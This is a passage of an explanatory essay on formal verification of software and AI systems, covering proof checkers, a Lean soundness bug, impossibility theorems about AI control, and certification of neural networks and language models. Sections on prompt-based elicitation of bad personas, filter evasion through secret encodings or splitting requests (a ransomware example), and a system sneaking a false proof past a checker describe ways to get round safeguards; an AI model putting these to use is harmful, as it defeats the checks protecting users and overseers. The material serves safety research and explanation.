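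A fault outside the proof can still crash a user's server, but the proof makes faults much easier to look for, because the search can concentrate on the assumptions and the connections between components. Some users of CompCert also plan around the limits of its proof. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes nuclear plant control software whose developers translate their code with CompCert and strictly avoid the extensions that its proof does not cover.

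Yampolskiy's premise that complex software always contains bugs is therefore too strong if it means that every substantial piece of code departs from its specification. The verified core of an optimising compiler is substantial, and tests that took years of computer time found no such departure in it. The premise is still defensible if it refers to whole systems, including everything their proofs assume.

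### Who checks the checker?

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification would never do for software what proof does for mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, explain it to students and build on it. Hardly anyone would do that for a long, dull proof about a payroll program. They added that real programs need complicated specifications and change all the time, and that even a small change can completely alter a program's behaviour, so a proof may become worthless when the program is revised.

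Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that they had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions. The seL4 project later provided evidence about how much work it takes to change verified software. Adding a simple new request to the kernel took one day, and adjusting the proof took less than a person-week. A major extension, which changed about 12 per cent of the kernel's prototype and added another 37 per cent, required 1.5 to 2 person-years of new proof work, about a third of the time the team had already spent on verification. Most of the old proof remained useful, but few commercial developers would accept such a delay.

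De Millo and his colleagues were right that people would not read these proofs. The original seL4 proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. A computer checks it instead, but Yampolskiy objects that the verifier is itself software. It would have to be verified by another program, which would need verifying in turn, and so on without end.

The usual reply is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People write these proofs in *proof assistants*, programs such as Isabelle, Coq and Lean. The assistant can reduce a proof to elementary steps that each apply one of a fixed set of logical rules. A small checker, often called a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), then confirms that every step follows its rule. If the software that searched for the proof has bugs and produces a faulty one, a sound checker will reject it.

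CompCert uses the same idea when it assigns values to a processor's few very fast storage slots. A complicated, unverified routine chooses the assignment. A simple, verified program then checks that no two values needed at the same time share a slot, and the compiler stops if the check fails.

Because checkers are small, many people can examine them, and programmers can write new ones. Lean (2026) lists independent checkers in different programming languages alongside its original one, and a false proof would have to pass every checker that someone ran it through. Researchers have also used one proof assistant to verify the foundations of another, as Anand and Rahli did for Nuprl using Coq in work that *QED at Large* (2020) surveys. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a logical system can prove about its own consistency, so at some point people have to trust the logic, a short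 program and the machine that runs it.

The regress therefore ends without certainty, but for ordinary mistakes the remaining doubt is small. The seL4 developers consider an error in their proof checker much less likely to cause problems than an error in their assumptions about hardware and assembly code. The newsletter Computer Things also rates bugs in proof software as far rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong. It mentions a more mundane danger, that most proof assistants let people mark a statement as true and prove it later, which they may forget to do.

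A bug in Lean that came to light in 2026 shows how a false proof can get past the checker. The security company Trail of Bits was using the AI model GPT-5.6 to review code when it found that Lean's mathematical definition of cutting a piece out of a text didn't match its compiled code. If the starting point was extremely far beyond the end of the text, the definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how to exploit this using an optional shortcut in Lean, which accepts the result of running compiled code as a step in a proof. The company used the shortcut to prove that an empty text was the same as a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean then accepted a very short, false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken mathematicians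 more than 350 years to prove.

The fault lay outside the small checker, because the shortcut had added Lean's compiler to the things a user must trust. Users can see this by having Lean list the assumptions a proof uses. Lean's developers finished fixing the problem within five days. An honest mathematician would rarely stumble on such a flaw, but a system trying to get a false proof accepted would have good reason to look for one. Yampolskiy's worry applies most strongly to that situation, and it is a reason to run important proofs through several independent checkers with the shortcuts forbidden.

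### Proofs written by AI

Verification has been rare because it took years of expert labour, but AI has begun to remove that obstacle. In 2026, ten AI agents working without human help built and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression program zlib. One of the main theorems they proved is that compressing any data below a certain size with lean-zip and then decompressing the result returns the original data.

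The round-trip theorem alone has the same weakness as the first specification of the larger number. A program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy the theorem but compress nothing. The agents also proved facts about the compression format, and Lean reports that the program passed zlib's existing tests. These proofs and tests partly address the weakness, but somebody still had to notice that the round-trip theorem was not enough.

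Another AI agent, Claude, then attacked the result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how the blogger removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran the program on more than 105 million malformed or unusual inputs in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code, although such errors have recurred in zlib for decades.

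It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that opens archive files had no proofs, and it used the size stated in an archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a stated size of several billion gigabytes could crash the program by making it try to reserve that much memory.

The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program may then write far more data than fits in the reserved space. The subtraction in the larger-number program goes wrong in the same way. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

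AI-written proofs are also getting longer. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic has announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines, 65 times the length of the original seL4 proof. If curl needed as much proof per line of code as seL4 did, its 176,000 lines would require about four million lines of proof. This estimate is rough because the two proofs use different languages, and the effort may grow faster than the program when invariants must hold throughout it. Still, length alone no longer seems a reason to rule out verifying a program of curl's size.

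Even when proofs become easier to produce, it is still just as hard to say what the program should do. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one sentence to state, and a mathematician can confirm that the 13 million lines prove that sentence rather than an easier one. The requirements for a network program run to many pages and change with almost every release. If an AI model writes the code, the proof and the specification, a checker can verify the proof, but someone who knows what the program is for still has to read the specification.

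## Do mathematical impossibility results rule out error-free AI?

People have proved some programs correct, including seL4 and CompCert, but this leaves open whether anyone could do the same for an advanced AI. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that mathematics already rules this out. He and others rely partly on undisputed theorems that are many decades old. The dispute is over what these theorems imply for AI, which depends on conditions that people often omit when they cite them.

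### Why no checker works for every program

The oldest of these results concerns the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a program will finish or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still running after a year might finish the next day.

Similar reasoning applies to forbidden actions. Suppose a checker could read any program and always correctly label it "unsafe" if it will ever delete the user's files and "safe" if it won't. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, deletes the files if the answer is "safe", and stops without touching them if the answer is "unsafe". Either answer would be wrong, so no checker can always be right. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use the same construction in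 *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, with an AI model in place of this program. They note that a program can get its own code by copying the part of memory that contains it.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Any program *M* can be wrapped in a new one that runs *M* in isolation, discards its output and then does something forbidden. The new program does the forbidden thing if and only if *M* finishes, so a perfect checker for forbidden behaviour could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which a computer can easily count.

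These proofs assume unlimited memory, so they do not strictly apply to real computers. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a larger computer could follow it until it stopped or returned to an earlier state and began to repeat itself. This is little practical help to someone who has to check an arbitrary program, because even 300 bits of memory allow about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues add that the larger computer would need a still larger one to check it.

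### Engineers can choose what to build

An engineer does not have to check arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that sometimes returns "don't know" and is right whenever it returns "safe". The company could sell a checker that approves only programs with no means of deleting files. It would reject the prankster's program, along with many harmless ones, but customers could rely on every approval.

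For some restricted classes of program, a checker can even answer every question. Each of the nine squares on a tic-tac-toe board is empty or holds a cross or a nought, so there are at most 19,683 positions. If a program always picks its move within a fixed number of steps, a computer can test it on every position and find out whether the program ever makes an illegal move. Yampolskiy himself gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a program that people can fully control.

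In principle, ordinary neural networks belong to the same class. Melo and colleagues point out that such a network performs a fixed number of simple calculations and then stops. If its input has *L* binary digits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. The question is therefore *decidable*, meaning that a finite procedure, in this case testing every input, would answer it. Nobody could carry out that procedure, because there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible messages of 1,000 characters, at eight digits per character.

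The guarantee disappears when developers put the network in a loop. An AI agent calls a model repeatedly, uses the results to decide what to do next, and may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose building agents that must reach a final state, for example by adding a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. A separate program, the judge, could then check each output and replace any that failed its test with a harmless default. The combined system would always pass the judge's test, but someone would still have to write a judge that captures what people want, which is again the problem of specification. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not by itself make a system aligned.

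They also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties of a system decidable, but this is true only if the inputs are limited as well. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run another program *M* for *n* steps, and misbehave if *M* has finished by then. It would halt for every *n*, but to know whether it misbehaves for some *n*, we would have to know whether *M* ever finishes. They also suggest adding a growing penalty for running time to the agent's goals. This is weaker than a counter because it works only if the agent pursues the goals it was given, which is one of the things the verification was supposed to establish.

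### Yampolskiy's proof and his estimate

Yampolskiy focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He tries to prove that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control, starting with an AI that follows every order literally. If someone orders it to "Disobey!", it disobeys whether or not it follows the order, so the AI is out of control either way.

This shows that no machine can carry out every sentence that looks like an order. No person could either, and an AI that replied that the order made no sense would harm nobody. At the other extreme, Yampolskiy considers an AI that decides for itself what is good for people. He argues that its values would have to differ from ours for its advice to be of much use, and that we would then be neither safe nor in control. However, a doctor who shares her patient's values can still give useful advice, because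 she knows more about medicine. Yampolskiy's worry may be serious, but it rests on a philosophical argument about values, not a mathematical result.

On Rice's theorem, Yampolskiy concedes the main point, that designers could in theory build a particular AI with the safety properties they want. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that the task is fortunately not to control a machine that might as well have arrived from outer space. Yampolskiy replies that the first general AI will probably come from people who are not trying to make it safe. A leading machine-learning conference may draw more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop up to 100, or about 1 per cent. Assuming safety researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, he gives them about a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI, which leaves about 91 per cent for what he calls an "arbitrary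 AI".

The 91 per cent is a guess about who will win a race, and attendance at a workshop is poor evidence for it. The word "arbitrary" also changes meaning. In Rice's theorem it means that the checker has to handle every possible program. An AI built by careless people is still one particular program, and the theorem does not settle whether anyone could prove it safe. Such a proof might be very hard to produce, but the difficulty would come from engineering.

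*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes a similar leap when it argues from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. A laptop's clock is quite predictable, even though the laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, including ones whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

Yampolskiy makes a better point about the burden of proof. When he wrote, he could find no proof or even rigorous argument that people can control a superintelligence. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a provably safe AI, but such an AI might not be intelligent enough to be worth building.

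### A limit based on complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a limit that applies to single decisions as well as to whole programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly requires a program about as long as the record itself.

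Hasan writes each action of an AI as a string *x* that contains the input, the output and the policy the AI should obey. He assumes that strings that comply with their policy are plentiful, making up at least a fixed share of all strings at infinitely many lengths. It follows that some of them are extremely complex. He then takes any fixed proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. For large enough *n*, he shows, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

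$$x \text{ complies, and } K(x) > n$$

where *K*(*x*) is the complexity of *x*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for *n* equal to a million. A program of perhaps 10,000 binary digits could search through all the system's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the *x* it mentions. But according to that proof, no program of a million digits or fewer can print *x*.

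The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant actions above a certain complexity. It shows only that the system cannot prove that an action is both compliant and above that complexity, and the obstacle is proving the complexity. As he notes, Gregory Chaitin had shown by 1974 that proof systems cannot prove high complexity, and that limit applies whether or not the statement also concerns compliance.

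Suppose a self-driving car must not exceed 30 miles an hour. Its input is a camera image full of random noise, which makes *x* very complex, and its output is a speed of 20. Proving that the car complies only requires comparing 20 with 30, not proving that the image is complex. The same is true of any policy that a program can check case by case. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each action, which would be impossible for complex actions if his broader conclusion were right.

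### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour?

The theorems about misuse concern language models more directly. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study whether training can protect a model against every prompt. They score sentences from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text and a well-behaved one:

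$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

*P* is the probability the model assigns to a passage, and *P*₋ and *P*₊ are the probabilities the bad and good sources assign to it. α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt, and safety training is meant to make it small.

A prompt changes the weight given to each source. If it contains text that the bad source would be much more likely to write, the model's continuation will draw more on that source. Suppose each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by e^β, which is about 148 when β is 5. Even if α is one in a billion, five such sentences bring the odds to about 72 to 1 in favour of the bad source.

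Wolf and colleagues prove that there is always a prompt that works, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

After this prompt, the model's next sentence scores, on average, at most a small margin ε above the bad source at its best. The required prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so training that makes the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences to the prompt when β is 5. Generating a thousand answers and keeping the best one adds the same amount.

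According to the abstract, this holds for any behaviour the model has a finite probability of showing. But the theorem also requires the bad source to score badly on average after every possible prompt, and to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. A model that produced an insult once in a million sentences, purely at random, would have a finite probability of being rude, but no prompt would make it ruder, because there would be no persistent bad source to bring out. Language models normally give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so the abstract's looser version would cover practically everything they could write.

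Real models meet some of the theorem's other conditions. A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, and the prompt can easily be long enough if a few sentences suffice. It is less clear whether models contain persistent bad sources. Nobody can extract one, so as a substitute, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the original chat model. The original turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

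That fits the theory, but disagreeable remarks are very different from working instructions for a weapon, which also require knowledge. The theorem is about the tone or tendency of the next sentence, and it covers the model without a separate filter. It gives good reason to distrust safety training that only makes a bad persona rare, but it doesn't rule out removing the persona through training, adjusting the model's internal calculations while it runs, or blocking the prompt with a filter.

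### Can a filter catch everything harmful?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three separate arguments that filters also have limits, which people citing the paper can easily confuse. One uses Rice's theorem to argue that no filter can decide, for every program a model might write, whether it is malicious. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly cover real systems, which have bounded inputs and memory. A filter can also refuse any code it can't classify.

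Another argument is a theorem about filters that see only the model's output. Suppose a user and a model share a secret code, and an encoded message counts as harmful if the user can decode it into harmful text. Any innocent-looking answer stands for a forbidden one in some code. A filter that doesn't know the code cannot rule this out, so it can guarantee that nothing harmful gets through only by blocking every answer.

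For this to work, the model must be able to apply whatever code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 made too many mistakes to do this reliably, but that models with tools for running programs might. The user must also explain the code to the model, and a filter that reads the whole conversation can see that explanation. The researchers accept that their theorem does not apply to such filters, and they did not consider filters that examine the model's internal calculations. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter that sees only outputs. A filter could still stop nearly all harmful answers in practice, because most innocent-looking answers are not in code.

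The paper's third argument, which it does not present as a theorem, is that a user can divide a harmful project into parts that are harmless on their own, request each in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards. One of its examples is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some of ransomware's functions also have ordinary uses, and a filter that sees one request at a time cannot tell what the user will do with the result.

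In the extreme case, a model allowed to give only two answers could still leak a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 requests, and the filter would have to let the user's odd instructions through every time. More realistic ways of splitting a request require the user to know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together. If the parts were single letters, the model would be no help to someone who didn't already know the text. Splitting is therefore most useful to people who already have much of the expertise they need.

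Reading each answer more carefully will not solve this problem, because each answer may be harmless on its own. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with measures such as monitoring users and restricting who may use which capabilities. A developer who looks at an account's requests together might recognise the project, unless the user spreads them over several accounts or takes some to another company's model.

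## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Nobody can test a neural network on every possible input, but a proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once, as the proof about the larger of two numbers did. Researchers have written programs that construct such proofs for trained networks, mostly image classifiers and small control systems. These proofs usually show that a network's answer is stable, not that it is right.

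### Small changes that flip an answer

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) point out that the alteration can be too small for a person to notice, which is worrying in a self-driving car that uses a network to recognise what its cameras see. Testing gives little protection, because a network can classify a photograph correctly and still fail on a nearly identical copy that nobody tried.

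The property that researchers most often try to prove is *local robustness*. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define it for an input *x*₀ that belongs to class *c*, such as a picture of a cat. The network must assign class *c* to every input *x* within a chosen distance ε:

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{the network assigns } x \text{ to class } c$$

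For pictures, the distance is often the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 1/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each value by one. Even a small picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, which allows more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ altered versions.

### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a program can deal with so many inputs. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which each lie between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

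$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Each hidden unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Many real networks use such units, called ReLUs. Suppose an engineer needs to know that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, computes the range of each unit separately. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of *h*₂, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose for the engineer. The true maximum is 1, and the method overestimates it because it treats the two units as independent, even though *h*₁ can reach 1 only when *x*₂ is 1 and *h*₂ only when *x*₂ is 0.

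The program can get a tighter bound by splitting the range of *x*₂ at 0.5 and bounding *y* on each half. If *x*₂ is at most 0.5, then *h*₁ is at most 0.5 and *h*₂ at most 1. If *x*₂ is at least 0.5, then *h*₁ is at most 1 and *h*₂ at most 0.5. Either way *y* is at most 1.5, which proves the property. In this method, called *branch and bound*, the program bounds the output on each piece, splits any piece where the bound is too loose, and stops when every piece passes or it finds an input that breaks the property.

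In this example, pieces of width *w* prove that *y* is at most 1 + *w*, so four pieces give a bound of 1.25, and a bound of 1.01 takes a hundred. A network with ten inputs that each needed a hundred pieces would have 10²⁰ combinations to check.

Better bounds reduce the splitting. Instead of a single number, the program can keep a formula that remembers the inputs. When a sum *z* ranges from −1 to 1, max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units and adding the results gives

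$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; x_1 + \frac{1}{2} \;\le\; 1.5$$

The *x*₂ terms cancel, so the program reaches 1.5 without splitting anything. The advantage grows with the number of layers, because each layer widens the intervals from the layer before it. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with intervals in parts of a six-layer network that reads handwritten digits, the computed limits on its outputs changed by more than 700.

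The program can prove the exact maximum by splitting on the units instead of the inputs. If *h*₁ is zero, *y* equals *h*₂. If only *h*₁ is positive, *y* equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. If both are positive, *y* equals 2*x*₁ − 1. In all three cases, *y* is at most 1.

### Why the cost grows so fast

Three cases are enough for two units, but a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of zero and positive units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network has only 300 units but about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Earlier tools could handle networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units.

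The Reluplex program puts off fixing the state of each unit for as long as possible, and in practice it could ignore many of the units. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that a network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

They also proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes". Here the question is whether any input breaks the property, and the evidence is such an input, which a computer can check by running it through the network. "Complete" means that any method that quickly answers this question for every network could also be used to quickly solve every other problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems. Nobody has found such a method, and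 most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof turns 3-SAT, a puzzle known to be hard, into a network. In 3-SAT, each variable is either true (1) or false (0), and the solver has to satisfy a long list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". A unit that computes max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other units can check that each input *x* is exactly 0 or 1 by computing *x* − 2 max(0, *x* − 0.5), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all these outputs zero is a solution to the puzzle, so a program that could always quickly tell whether such an input exists could also solve the puzzle quickly.

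NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and programs have become much faster on the networks that engineers care about. The original checks of the ACAS Xu networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 questions in a standard set about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

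Those results come from an annual contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part, running on rented machines with at most one graphics processor. The networks had between about 100 weights and 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. These are some of its results:

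| Networks | Weights | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 is a well-known network that sorts photographs into everyday categories. Each of the 18 proofs about it covers small changes to a single photograph, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them. The proofs do not show how the network behaves on photographs in general.

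Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The benchmark's transformers have about one two-thousandth as many weights as VGG16, yet more than a third of the questions about them remained open after 100 seconds each. The outputs of transformers, the type of network used in language models, are hard to bound because transformers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input. The benchmark's designers had already made these ones unusually small and replaced one standard component to make the task manageable. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions, but it gave ten wrong or incomplete answers elsewhere in the contest. False claims of proof would rarely be caught on this benchmark, because the designers had removed most pictures for which an attack was known to work.

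*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) examined five language models, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion weights. The largest is about 500 times the size of VGG16 and more than 900,000 times the size of the vision transformers. Leading companies seldom publish the sizes of their newest models, which are probably larger.

More computing power helps only up to a point. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two processors and roughly halved the peak memory each one needed, but the bounds became much looser for deep networks. A version that kept the bounds identical saved 34 to 39 per cent. They found that most of the memory used during branch and bound held the adjustable slopes of the linear bounds rather than the weights. The program stores these slopes separately for every unit.

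Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers of small pictures trained in this way. One that was trained to withstand changes of two steps in each colour value classified 83.5 per cent of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0 per cent that such changes would not alter the correct answer. For a network of the same design trained to withstand eight steps, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. So a network can be provably robust on many pictures and still misclassify a large share of the rest.

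The verification tools have bugs too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a benchmark built around well-hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such failures, even though its makers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote much of the code. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants do.

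Many of the tools also work with exact numbers, but a processor rounds its results, and two processors may add the same numbers in different orders. Very close to the boundary between two answers, the rounding can determine which one the network gives. This is a milder form of the fault in the program that compared *a* − *b* with zero.

### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Another method, *randomised smoothing*, works on much larger networks because it doesn't analyse the weights. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If someone slightly alters a picture of a cat, its noisy copies will still look much like those of the original, so the share that the network labels "cat" can't drop sharply.

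A theorem makes this precise. Suppose that the noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that "cat" wins a share *p* of the votes, where *p* is more than half. No change smaller than the following distance can alter the winner:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a straight boundary separates the noisy pictures that the network calls cats from those it doesn't. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, shows that no other boundary is worse.

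If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and *p* is 0.99, then *R* is about 0.58. An attacker could use all of that to move one colour value by more than half its range. But a picture for VGG16 has 150,528 values, and an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each by only 0.0015, less than half a step on the scale of 0 to 255. Adding more noise increases σ, but the network then recognises the pictures less reliably and *p* falls.

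The certificate covers one picture and changes to it up to the distance *R*. It applies to the voting procedure, not to the network alone, and has a small chance of being wrong because the program estimates *p* from a limited number of copies. It also doesn't show that the label is correct, so a network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog can receive a certificate for "dog" with a large *R*.

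Text needs a different kind of noise from images, because a word cannot be changed slightly in the way that a pixel's brightness can. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes deleting randomly chosen *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads, and certifying the result against a limited number of replaced tokens. For example, if a request has 100 tokens, each copy keeps ten of them at random, and an attacker replaces three of the 100, about 27 per cent of the copies will contain at least one replacement. So if at least 78 per cent of the copies of the original request lead to a refusal, most copies will still do so whichever three tokens the attacker replaces. But the certificate does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request, and the system also has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its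 tokens.

An earlier defence, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on two types of attack and found that their success rate declined exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. It therefore proposes a weaker assumption, that a jailbreak altered this much fails with at least a stated probability. This is more realistic, but the probability comes from known attacks, and a new one could behave differently.

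### No specification for harm

Even with unlimited computing power, a proof about a network would still need a precise statement to prove. Engineers could write one for ACAS Xu because its five inputs are physical quantities, so "far enough away" can be stated as a number. Nobody can define a cat in terms of colour values, but local robustness doesn't need such a definition. It requires the network's answer to stay the same for all pictures close to one that a person has already labelled.

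Neither approach works for a rule such as "do not help anyone cause harm". Harm is not a physical quantity that the model receives as an input, and a small change to a request can change its meaning. Replacing "prevent" with "cause" in a question about gas leaks should change the answer completely. Someone can also reword a dangerous request entirely without making it any safer.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the environment, which can be hard to write down for an AI system. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. A chatbot's environment includes everyone who might read its answers, and whether an answer does harm often depends on what they do with it. For example, a doctor could use a paragraph about a poison to treat a patient, and a murderer could use the same paragraph to choose a dose.

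Seshia and colleagues say it is hard and "perhaps even impossible" to write a specification for a learned component when its task resembles the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, it is difficult to specify what a network must do to recognise pedestrians, but easy to require that a self-driving car keep a minimum distance from every object.

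Developers can state some rules for a chatbot exactly, such as a ban on printing a particular password. But a filter that checks every answer can enforce such a rule without any proof about the model's weights. A proof about the model is more useful when a developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove any filter.

### Certifying language models

Researchers who want to certify language models therefore have to choose a simpler substitute for harm. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark that does this with two small networks meant to screen what users type. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Software generates rewordings with the same meaning, and the verifier tries to prove that every point in the smallest box containing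 all the rewordings is classified correctly.

The two best tools settled all 1,080 questions, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. Many of the counterexamples may not matter in practice, since a point inside the box need not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs do not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or the language model that produced the numbers, which is much larger than the network under test.

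Wadhwa and colleagues work with full-sized language models. They accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they instead use a *checker*, a program that passes or fails each finished answer. A checker might search for private email addresses, look for insecure code or rate how abusive the text is. For a single prompt, their program, BEAVER, calculates limits on the probability that the model's answer will pass.

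A language model writes one token at a time and gives a probability for every possible next token. BEAVER keeps a tree of partial answers and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the finished answers that pass have a total probability of 62 per cent, those that fail have 8 per cent, and unfinished answers have the remaining 30 per cent. The chance of passing must then be between 62 and 92 per cent. If the developer requires 95 per cent, the program can already certify the prompt as risky. Otherwise it can continue until the limits are close enough. These limits are certain, unlike an estimate from a few hundred sampled answers, but the gap between them may close slowly because long answers branch into so many possibilities.

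In tests on leaked personal information, insecure code and toxic text, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method with the same budget. Wadhwa and colleagues then surrounded requests with instructions intended to bring out bad behaviour. Their most striking certificates are proofs that models are unsafe. For every model and task, at least 42 per cent of these contexts were risky, with 95 per cent confidence.

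*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also calculates formal bounds on the probability of harmful output. It uses the model's internal calculations to identify a direction associated with harmful tokens, which can guide the search towards rare but dangerous answers. Wadhwa and colleagues observe about related work that a method that proves only a lower bound on the probability of harmful answers can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

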